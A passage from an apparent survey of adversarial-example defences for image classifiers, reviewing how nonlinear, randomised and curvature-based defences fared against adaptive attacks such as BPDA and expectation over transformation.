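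But a flat response also makes the gradient vanish. A sigmoid unit with a total input of 20 outputs $1-2\times10^{-9}$, which single precision rounds to exactly 1. The factor g(1 − g) in the gradient is then exactly 0, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find how to move the unit out of its flat region, even if the edge is near.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, examined saturated sigmoid and ReLU networks and found that gradient-based attacks had failed because the gradients were either exactly zero or numerically unstable. A simple way of stabilising the gradients made the attacks succeed efficiently. They added that attacks which use no gradients, or which estimate them from outputs, might well have worked anyway.

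Nayebi and Ganguli also found that their networks had a few large weights and many close to zero, and showed that such weights can protect even a linear classifier. This follows from the linear argument, because how far an attacker can shift the output depends on the sum of the absolute weights. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same Euclidean length as a single weight of 1, but their absolute values sum to 10 rather than 1. Having a few large weights may therefore make a classifier more robust when a few inputs suffice for the task, but this robustness does not come from saturation or nonlinearity.

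### RBF units return

Goodfellow and colleagues had liked RBF networks in 2014 but could not train deep ones to low error. Two papers in 2018 addressed that problem.

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, kept an ordinary convolutional network for everything except the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a short list of features f(x). For each digit k, the last layer then computes a distance

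$$d_k(x)=\|A_k^\top f(x)+b_k\|_p^p,$$

where training sets $A_k$ and $b_k$, and the network chooses the digit with the smallest distance. If even the smallest distance exceeds a threshold, the network rejects the image. The usual linear last layer grows more confident as the features move further from the boundary, even in regions where there were no training images. With distances, an attack that pushes the features into empty space should end in a rejection.

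The training loss pulls each image towards its own class and pushes the other classes out to a margin λ:

$$d_y(x)+\sum_{j\ne y}\max\big(0,\lambda-d_j(x)\big).$$

Because this works on the distances directly, the gradient does not vanish far from a centre. With rejection turned off, the network reached 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.06% for the same network with an ordinary last layer.

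Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested their RBF network by running a standard software package on its default settings against 100 test images, trying to turn each image into each of the nine wrong digits. Their best version of the network had trained on noisy images and used a threshold strict enough to lower accuracy on unattacked images to 95%. The iterated sign attack reached an average of 0.03 wrong digits per image on this version, and 1.16 on an ordinary network trained with the same noise. The attack was weak, because it should have succeeded far more often than that on an undefended network. Without the noise, and with a looser threshold, it reached more wrong digits on the RBF network than on the ordinary one (3.93 compared with 1.03), although it made larger changes to the images.

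The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 often did make the network output the chosen digit. The changes averaged 0.108 per pixel for the best version and 0.075 for the ordinary network trained with noise. Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that many of the altered images had come to resemble the target digit, which would be a success for the defence. Loosening the threshold on the same network can only make it easier to fool, yet the average change rose to 0.116. Either the attack was not finding the smallest changes, or the two averages cover different images.

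De Alfaro went further and built whole networks out of RBF-like units. His "RBFI" unit computes

$$\exp\Big(-\max_i\,\big(u_i(x_i-w_i)\big)^2\Big),$$

where w is the unit's centre and each $u_i\ge 0$ controls how much input i matters. The maximum is there to defeat the linear argument, in which many small changes add up. The RBFI unit responds at any moment only to the input that is furthest out, and a small change of ε shifts its output by at most $\sqrt{2/e}\,\max_i u_i$ times ε, however many inputs there are. (The paper prints the square of that factor, but its numerical results fit the version given here.)

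These units are hard to train with ordinary gradients because $e^{-z}$ is nearly flat when z is large. De Alfaro therefore replaced its derivative, $-e^{-z}$, with $-1/\sqrt{1+z}$ during training. At z = 9, the true derivative is about -0.0001 and the substitute is about -0.32. He also let the maximum operation pass gradients to inputs that were close to the largest. With these "pseudogradients", one network's accuracy on MNIST rose from about 86% to 97%.

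He then compared networks of the same size on MNIST with a budget of 0.3:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |
| RBFI | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% | 96.23% |

The ReLU results undermine the test. The iterated sign attack reduced the undefended ReLU network's accuracy to almost zero, but PGD, with the same budget, a hundred steps and twenty restarts, left it at 67.40%. This version of PGD followed the gradient itself instead of taking its sign, and de Alfaro suggests that it concentrated on too few pixels. Because it missed two thirds of the adversarial examples in this network, we cannot learn much from its results on a defended one.

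The results against the sign attacks are no more reassuring, since de Alfaro himself says that the gradient near a valid image probably gives only limited information about where the adversarial examples are. The bound on each unit does not establish robustness either. Multiplied through four layers, it comes to about 44, so a change of 0.3 in the pixels could in principle move an output by 13, although outputs only range from 0 to 1.

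A convincing test of either RBF design would need attacks built for that design. Against the rejecting network, the attacker could minimise the distance to a wrong digit until that distance falls below the rejection threshold. Against RBFI units, the attacker could try signed steps with both the true derivatives and the ones de Alfaro invented for training. Attacks that replaced the true derivative with a more convenient one had already worked against a different defence earlier that year.

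### Thermometer encoding and BPDA

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, a paper whose authors include Goodfellow, put the nonlinearity at the very front of the network. They replaced each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not those from 0.7 to 1.0, so its code is 1111110000. The number of ones increases with the pixel's brightness, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer increases with temperature.

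In an ordinary first layer, a pixel contributes its brightness times a single weight, so its contribution is linear in brightness. After the encoding, each entry has its own weight, so a pixel of 0.66 contributes $w_1+\dots+w_6$. As brightness increases, the contribution can rise, fall and rise again in steps, which lets the network respond to brightness in a very nonlinear way. Buckman and colleagues offered evidence that the network learned more nonlinear decision boundaries as a result.

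The steps also shatter the gradient. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\sum_{k=1}^{l}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}\,\frac{\partial \tau_k}{\partial x},$$

and the second factor is zero everywhere except at a threshold, where it doesn't exist. More precise arithmetic won't help, because zero is the correct answer. Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD could not work here, so they designed an attack of their own that searches over the codes, and used it for both training and testing. They reported that the encoding, combined with adversarial training, raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

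Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with a method that they named backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It uses the real network to compute the loss, but borrows the derivative of a smoother function wherever the real derivative is useless. For thermometer encoding they chose

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big).$$

For a pixel of 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the true code. (Rounding down, as instructed in the paper, would give ten zeros.) One step of the attack then goes as follows.

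1. Encode the pixel as 1111110000, run the real network on the code and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards from the loss to the ten entries in the usual way. This gives ten slopes, $g_1$ to $g_{10}$, because everything after the encoding has ordinary derivatives.
3. To get from the entries back to the pixel, use the slope of the stand-in, which is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the last four. The pixel's gradient is therefore taken to be $g_1+\dots+g_6$.
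4. Move the pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, keep it within ε of its original value, encode it afresh and repeat.

The estimate is crude. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can only move between 0.629 and 0.691, where it crosses no threshold, so its code can't change. A pixel of 0.68 can pass 0.7 and switch on the seventh entry, but the stand-in gives that entry no weight until the pixel reaches 0.7. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because of errors like these, and that the errors matter less over many steps.

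Using the stand-in to compute both the loss and the gradient was many times less effective than keeping the real encoding for the loss, presumably because the network had never seen a code like 0.56, 0.46, 0.36 in training.

On CIFAR-10, a network with thermometer encoding but no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy against Buckman and colleagues' own attack with a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0% with the same budget and 1% with half of it, so the encoding by itself gave no measurable protection.

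With adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same tests, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the weaker attack and learned to resist only that. Buckman and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, so their white-box attack, which left 80%, was evidently weak.

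BPDA works against thermometer encoding and also against the many defences that clean up the image before classifying it, for instance by JPEG compression or by rounding the pixel values. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can treat the cleaning step as if it did nothing during the backward pass.

### Layers that jump

Xiao and colleagues designed their defence to destroy gradients. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), they replaced the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. They set k to a fixed fraction γ of the layer's size, so with γ = 0.1 only a tenth of the units stay on.

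The new rule can make a layer's output jump, whereas a ReLU's output changes slope where the unit switches on but stays continuous. If two units have values of 1.00 and 0.99 and only one can win, the layer outputs (1.00, 0). Raising the second value by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 1.01). A large layer has many such near-ties, and each change of winner alters the next layer's inputs, which can change the winners there too. The gradient is still easy to compute, but it describes the network only within the tiny region where the set of winners stays the same.

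On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They also tested the network on adversarial examples made with a separately trained copy, which they regarded as the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights, so examples often transfer poorly between them. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original tests did not include an attacker who has the training data and can also query the network.

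Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When they plotted the network's scores along a random direction, they saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. PGD computed the slope of one plateau and then stepped across many others.

They therefore looked at the loss on a coarser scale. At each step they estimated an average gradient from M = 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, in essence

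$$\bar g(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j),$$

with noise $\delta_j$ whose standard deviation equalled the budget of 8/255. The jumps largely cancelled out and left a slope that the attack could follow. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

That second figure is worse than having no special layer, since ordinary networks with adversarial training classify around half of the images correctly at this budget. Like thermometer encoding, the layer made adversarial examples hard to find during training as well as during an attack.

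The attack computes about two million gradients per image, whereas a 40-step PGD attack computes 40. That difference could matter to a criminal with a small budget. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of defence in general, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a classifier more robust. They are right about robust accuracy. A defender who wants credit for making attacks slower should claim only that, and show that no attack needs less computation. Tramèr and colleagues themselves suggest looking for a smooth approximation to the winner-takes-all rule, which might make the averaging unnecessary.

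### What the attacks did not refute

These attacks defeated particular networks but did not show that nonlinear classifiers in general are fragile. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke might still improve robustness, and they ask anyone who claims this to test it against a strong adaptive attack.

There is good reason to think some nonlinear functions are robust. The stripe detector from the toy problem is one. Adversarially trained networks are also nonlinear, and they kept about half their accuracy under the attacks that reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding alone to zero.

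Whether nonlinearity helps depends on where it acts. The stripe detector's ReLUs switch off the rows or columns that carry no stripe, so its answer stays the same throughout the budget. Scaling up the logits changes the gradient at every point but doesn't move the decision boundary. The winner-takes-all layers made the loss change many times within a thousandth of the input range, which is far smaller than the budget of 8/255, so an attacker can still find the direction of the boundary by measuring the loss at a coarser scale.

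Saturated units are a less clear-cut case, because a flat response would protect a network if the attacker could not push the units out of saturation within the perturbation budget. A zero gradient at the original image doesn't show whether the attacker can do this. Brendel and Bethge found that the attacker could in the networks they tested.

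## Randomised defences and the attack that averages over them, 2017 to 2018

An attacker using PGD assumes that the classifier stays the same from one step to the next. If the defender redraws part of the classifier for every prediction, each step targets a version that the next prediction won't use. In 2017 and 2018, several groups built image classifiers on this idea and reported large gains in robust accuracy. Most of those gains disappeared once attackers averaged their gradients over many draws.

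### Random spam filters

Randomised defences were proposed before they were used in deep learning. Barreno and colleagues suggested randomising the decision boundary in a 2006 paper. In 2008 Biggio, Fumera and Roli took up the suggestion in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* and worked out what a spammer loses by not knowing exactly where a filter's boundary lies. Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues (2016) point out that attackers were already using randomness themselves, with malware writers hiding known exploits behind random strings.

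Biggio and his co-authors treat evasion as a game in which the spammer gains points when a message gets through but loses points for every change to it. In their example, the filter is equally likely to be strict or lax, and getting through earns 5 points. The spammer can make one of two changes. The first loses 3 points and gets the message past the lax filter only, and the second loses 6 and gets it past both. A spammer who knows that the lax filter is running makes the first change and comes out 2 points ahead. If the spammer doesn't know which filter is running, the first change has an even chance of earning 5 points, so it loses 0.5 on average, and the second loses 1. The spammer's best choice is then to leave the message unchanged, and both filters catch it.

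They tested this on SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 rules. They trained 100 alternative sets of weights, each on its own random sample of 1,000 emails, and had the filter use one set chosen at random. A simulated spammer could lower the score from any rule but incurred a penalty equal to the reduction. On average, the filter missed 0.97% of unaltered spam. It missed 19.55% when the spammer knew which weights were in use, and 11.21% when the spammer knew only the 100 possible sets.

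This spammer allowed for the randomness by maximising the expected gain over all 100 filters, yet the randomness still prevented over 40% of the misses. The defence worked because hedging against several filters costs the spammer money. Research on images usually assumes that any change within the budget ε carries no penalty. If one change within that budget beats both filters, an attacker can make it without knowing which filter is running.

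### What the image defences randomised

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomised the size and position of the picture. They resized a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame and filled the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. The network needs no retraining, and it kept between 97% and 99% of its correct answers on unaltered photographs.

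In the first tests, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack reduced an ordinary ImageNet network, Inception-v3, to 0% accuracy. When Xie and colleagues gave the same altered photographs to the randomised version, it classified 96.9% of them correctly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the method, combined with adversarial training, came second in the defence track of a 2017 contest. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. However, the contest gave every defence the same altered images, so it did not test any defence against an attack designed for it.

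Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Three of their methods use randomness:

- Cropping averages the network's predictions over 30 random crops of the image.
- Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them.
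- Image quilting replaces each patch of five by five pixels with one from a million patches of clean photographs, chosen at random from the ten closest matches.

They argued that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable. The attacker then has to find a change that works for a distribution of images, and can't calculate it by ordinary backpropagation.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. In each layer, they make r random draws from the units, with replacement. The chance of picking unit j on any one draw is proportional to the size of its activation $h_j$:

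$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},\qquad h_j\;\rightarrow\;\begin{cases}\dfrac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r} & \text{if unit } j \text{ comes up at least once}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The denominator is the unit's chance of surviving, so dividing by it keeps the unit's average output the same. For example, if a layer has four units with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four draws are made, the largest unit survives 87% of the time and its output rises to 4.6 when it does. The smallest survives 34% of the time, with its output raised to 2.9. Pruning therefore mostly removes weakly active units, and Dhillon and colleagues could apply it to a trained network without retraining.

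Game theory motivated the pruning defence. In a zero-sum game between attacker and defender, the best strategy for each side is generally random. That is a reason to consider random defences, but it does not show that this way of pruning is a good strategy.

Other groups randomised the weights or the choice of network. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, added a little Gaussian noise to a trained network's weights and reported a gain in resilience of up to 74.2%. They also trained a pool of networks from different starting weights and picked one at random to answer each query. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes two related methods from the same period. One switches off units with equal probability, and the other adds noise before every convolutional layer.

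Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, altered a handwritten 0 until a network misclassified it, then sampled 10,000 random points close to the altered image. The network still labelled most of those points 0. Their classifier therefore samples random points around each input and returns their majority label, which makes it an averaged classifier.

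Their measurement also helps explain the success of the other defences. Many attacks at the time looked for the smallest change that would fool the network, so the altered image ended up just over the decision boundary. Almost any small disturbance, to the image or to the weights, can put it back on the correct side. Such disturbances are less likely to undo an attack that pushes the image further past the boundary.

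### Expectation over transformation

The attacker does not need to predict the defender's next draw, only to find a change that works on most draws. A natural quantity to maximise is the average loss over the random numbers r. If r takes a finite number of values with probabilities p(r), the average is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\nabla_x\sum_r p(r)\,L(f_r(x),y)=\sum_r p(r)\,\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big].$$

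The same holds for continuous noise if the loss is reasonably smooth. A white-box attacker can run a copy of the classifier, make k draws and compute

$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

PGD then uses $\hat g$ in place of the ordinary gradient, with new draws at every step. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), another paper led by Athalye, introduced it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In that paper, the randomness came from the position of the camera. Athalye and colleagues later applied the method to randomness that a defender adds on purpose.

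The attack worked on activation pruning even though the identity is only approximate there. The probabilities $p_j$ depend on the image, and averaging the gradients over draws ignores how they change with it.

Suppose the average gradient at one pixel is 1, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. If an attacker averages $k$ draws, the standard deviation falls to $3/\sqrt{k}$, so the estimate has the right sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k}/3)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

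| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign | Share of the possible rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 85% | 71% |
| 30 | 97% | 93% |

The last column gives the effect of one signed step on a linear loss, assuming every pixel has the same signal and noise. Each pixel with the wrong sign cancels one with the right sign, so a step with 63% of its signs right achieves 63 − 37 = 26% of the possible rise in loss. Even a single draw therefore raises the loss somewhat, and PGD with new draws at each step partly averages out the noise across steps.

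The number of draws an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. With noise thirty times the signal, the attacker would need 1,000 draws to get the sign right 85% of the time. The number of possible patterns does not affect this requirement if the gradients vary equally, so ten draws from 12,528 patterns give about as good an estimate as ten draws from a million. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

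Averaging gradients over a defence's random draws works only if a single change to the input can fool most draws. If different draws require opposite changes, their gradients cancel and leave the attacker no direction to follow. Experiments were needed to show whether the draws of these defences shared a weakness that a single change could exploit.

### The three defences under attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked activation pruning on CIFAR-10 by averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step. Accuracy fell to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the pruning formula divides by a unit's chance of surviving, and that chance is close to zero for a barely active unit.

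EOT reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 with random resizing and padding to 0.0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported under their strongest attack. It used a perturbation budget of 0.031, slightly smaller than the 10/255 (about 0.039) they had allowed. For every image, it made the model predict a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any misclassification.

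The same approach defeated the input transformations of Guo and colleagues. EOT alone worked against random cropping. Total variance minimisation and quilting also contain steps with no usable derivative, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA, the method that had defeated thermometer encoding. With the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

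Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on resizing as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten of ten random draws. An altered image that fooled half of all draws would pass this test about once in a thousand attempts, so their images must have fooled nearly every draw, and a vote over many draws would not have helped the defender. Pruning did slightly better under the same rule, but its accuracy was still below 10% at a budget of 0.031.

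### Why the defenders' own tests missed this

Dhillon and colleagues derived the averaged gradient themselves and estimated it from 100 draws in their one-step attack on pruning. They also ran an iterated attack with ten draws per step, the same number as in the attack that later broke the defence. Athalye and colleagues are not quite fair to this work when they say that Dhillon and colleagues tested pruning only with a single gradient step, and that a gradient from one draw is ineffective.

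The iterated attack moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and stopped when it had used up the budget, so it took only four steps for a budget of four levels out of 255. Athalye and colleagues generally ran their attacks for at least 100 steps, and they had also repaired the exploding gradients. Dhillon and colleagues left open why pruning seemed to work when Gaussian noise on the weights or activations did not. Exploding gradients might be part of the answer if they also affected Dhillon and colleagues' attack, because adding noise, unlike pruning, involves no division by a number close to zero.

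With a budget of four levels, Dhillon and colleagues' pruned network was 76.7% accurate under the iterated attack, but only 50.8% accurate on adversarial examples made for the unpruned network, without any allowance for randomness. A white-box attacker could have used those examples, so the true robust accuracy was at most 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to the computation and noise involved in attacking a random network. They were probably right, but this meant that the higher figure reflected the weakness of the iterated attack.

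Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the random resizing. Their strongest attacker looked for a single change that worked on 21 fixed patterns. With Carlini and Wagner's method, this attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.6% on those patterns, but accuracy was still 62.9% on newly drawn ones. The attack had overfitted to the 21 patterns. EOT avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step.

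They described attacking all 12,528 patterns together as "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge. An attacker doesn't need to process every pattern, however, because a modest random sample at each step is enough. One of their own experiments, which had only four patterns, should have raised doubts that computation was the obstacle. They placed an image of 330 by 330 pixels in one of the four corners of a slightly larger frame, designed the attack on three corners and tested it on the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the images correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Attacking four patterns instead of three would have taken little extra computation, so a shortage of computing power can't explain this result.

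Guo and colleagues tested a less informed attacker, which had the network's weights but did not know that the defender would transform the image. Against this attacker, networks trained on transformed images had accuracies of 41–50% for cropping, 31–48% for total variance minimisation, and 31–40% for quilting. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was especially important for a strong defence, but their experiments could not establish this because the attacker did not account for the transformations or their randomness.

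In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew one network perfectly, but the defender answered with another from the pool or with a noisy copy. They acknowledge that the pool works only if some of its networks stay secret. An attacker who knew the whole pool could average over it. Dhillon and colleagues had also tried adding noise to the weights and found no significant benefit when the attacker averaged over it. The two papers used different networks and attacks, but their results fit the view that weight noise mainly stops attackers who don't allow for it.

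### Nine defences from one conference

The three random defences were part of a larger case study by Athalye and colleagues. It covered the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, including a detector that its designers had not meant as a defence. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the new attacks. Budgets and datasets differ, so the table does not rank the defences.

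| Defence | Dataset | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Missing | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Missing or random | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | Missing or misleading | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
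| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model of typical images to replace the input with a more typical image before classifying it. The table shows thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend without the adversarial training that their designers suggested adding.

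Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. They found adversarial examples that Defense-GAN would have passed on unchanged if its search for a replacement image were perfect. The search is imperfect, though, and their attack on the actual defence succeeded only 45% of the time.

The two defences whose claims held up both train the network on adversarial examples. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.015, but its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed about the same accuracy. The case study is better evidence about how researchers tested defences than about randomness, because four of the seven defences that failed did not depend mainly on random draws, and the three that did represent only a few of the many ways to randomise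 a classifier.

### Secrecy and cost

Athalye and colleagues report in a footnote that the designers of the input transformations replied that their defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the exact quilting process. The attacker knew how quilting works and how it chooses among patches, but never had access to the random draws, so the reply can't be an objection that the attack used them.

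Keeping some of that secret might well help. A defender could treat the collection of patches as a key and replace it from time to time, which would fit Kerckhoffs' principle better than hiding the whole method. This benefit would have to be tested against an attacker who builds a substitute collection from similar photographs. In the spam experiment, hiding the draw kept out more spam, but this supports a narrower form of the argument because that attacker was penalised for every change.

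In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) tested three defences against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They tested random cropping, Cao and Gong's voting method and their own method, which adds random noise to each pixel and then simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colours. Random preprocessing could be effective against attackers who did not know about it. Attackers who knew everything except the random draws defeated all three defences with BPDA and EOT.

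More randomness forced these attackers to run more iterations or make larger changes. Sharad and colleagues therefore suggest that random defences could be useful where attackers must work in real time or can change the input only slightly. But defenders can add only limited randomness, because it also causes mistakes on ordinary images. In Dhillon and colleagues' iterated test, pruning reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.8% to 83.3%.

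## Why a more linear loss goes with robustness, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training withstood the attacks that broke the nonlinear and random defences, so researchers began to study how it changes a network. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it makes the loss around each image much closer to linear. Four years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear and hoped that more nonlinear models would resist them.

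### What adversarial training changes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks, a common type of image network, already trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then trained them on adversarial examples for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data) for CIFAR-10 or 10 for SVHN. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

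They estimated the curvature of the loss at 100 random test images before and after the extra training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature in one direction. In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were close to zero. The extra training made the large ones far smaller. The decision boundaries also became flatter and moved further from the images.

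### How curvature brings the boundary closer

To see why this might matter, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss near an image x by a quadratic function:

$$\ell(x+r)\approx \ell(x)+g^\top r+\tfrac12\, r^\top H r.$$

Let r be the attacker's change, g the input gradient at x, and H the Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue ν is assumed not to be negative. With two classes, the network makes a mistake once the loss passes t = log 2, so the attacker has to raise the loss by c = t − ℓ(x). Let r* be the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that does so.

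A change of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the slope and να²/2 through the curvature. The attacker therefore can't succeed until ‖g‖α + να²/2 reaches c. Solving that quadratic equation for α gives the lower bound

$$\|r^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

If ‖g‖ = c = 1 and there is no curvature, the shortest fooling change has length 1. The bound falls to 0.73 at ν = 1, 0.50 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12. The slope at the original image is the same in all these cases, but with higher curvature the loss can steepen as the attacker moves away, so a shorter change may be enough.

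Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which is needed to show that curvature does harm because the true distance might be much larger than the lower bound. The upper bound has the same form but replaces ‖g‖ with |gᵀu|, where u is the direction of greatest curvature, so the two bounds coincide if the gradient points along u. The average alignment between the gradient and u on CIFAR-10 was 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, where 1 is perfect alignment and two random directions score about 0.02. In the example with ν = 4, an alignment of 0.43 puts the shortest fooling change between 0.50 and 0.61, and one of 0.90 puts it between 0.50 and 0.52.

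The theorem compares losses that differ only in curvature, but a steeper slope also shortens the smallest change that fools the classifier. In the example, a loss with no curvature and twice the slope has a shortest fooling change of 0.50, the same as the lower bound for the original slope with a curvature of 4. The quadratic approximation may also be poor across a whole perturbation budget, especially for an ordinary network whose gradient changes quickly.

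### Penalising curvature directly

Low curvature might have been a side effect of whatever really makes adversarially trained networks robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tried to produce it without adversarial training. They called their method CURE, for curvature regularisation, and added this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|}.$$

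CURE's penalty compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away. The penalty is zero if the gradient doesn't change, as when the loss is linear. Checking every direction would take too much computation, so CURE checks the direction FGSM would take, where curvature tends to be high. This needs two backward passes per batch, compared with around ten for a strong attack, by the CURE paper's estimate.

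They fine-tuned trained networks with the CURE penalty for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. CURE raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. On a wider network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is not controlled. CURE also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

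A penalty on gradients could easily have produced gradient obfuscation, but stronger attacks showed that the robustness was real. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wider network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. CURE did not fully match adversarial training, however. When Qin and colleagues later attacked a published CURE network by targeting each wrong class separately, it kept 37.57% accuracy, compared with 44.54% for a published adversarially trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their penalty may miss effects beyond the second order, or that they did not find the best settings.

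### Why robust networks are easy to attack well

If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the original image already points towards the highest-loss image within the budget, so further steps add little to the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with the smaller budget of 4/255, and the table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | One step (FGSM) | Seven steps (PGD) | Twenty steps (PGD) |
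|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

They call this somewhat paradoxical, because a simple attack on the robust network does nearly as well as an elaborate one, which in one sense makes the network easier to fool. It is still robust because even the best attack can't raise the loss very far. Against the ordinary network, the attacker gains a great deal by recomputing the gradient, because it changes as the attack proceeds.

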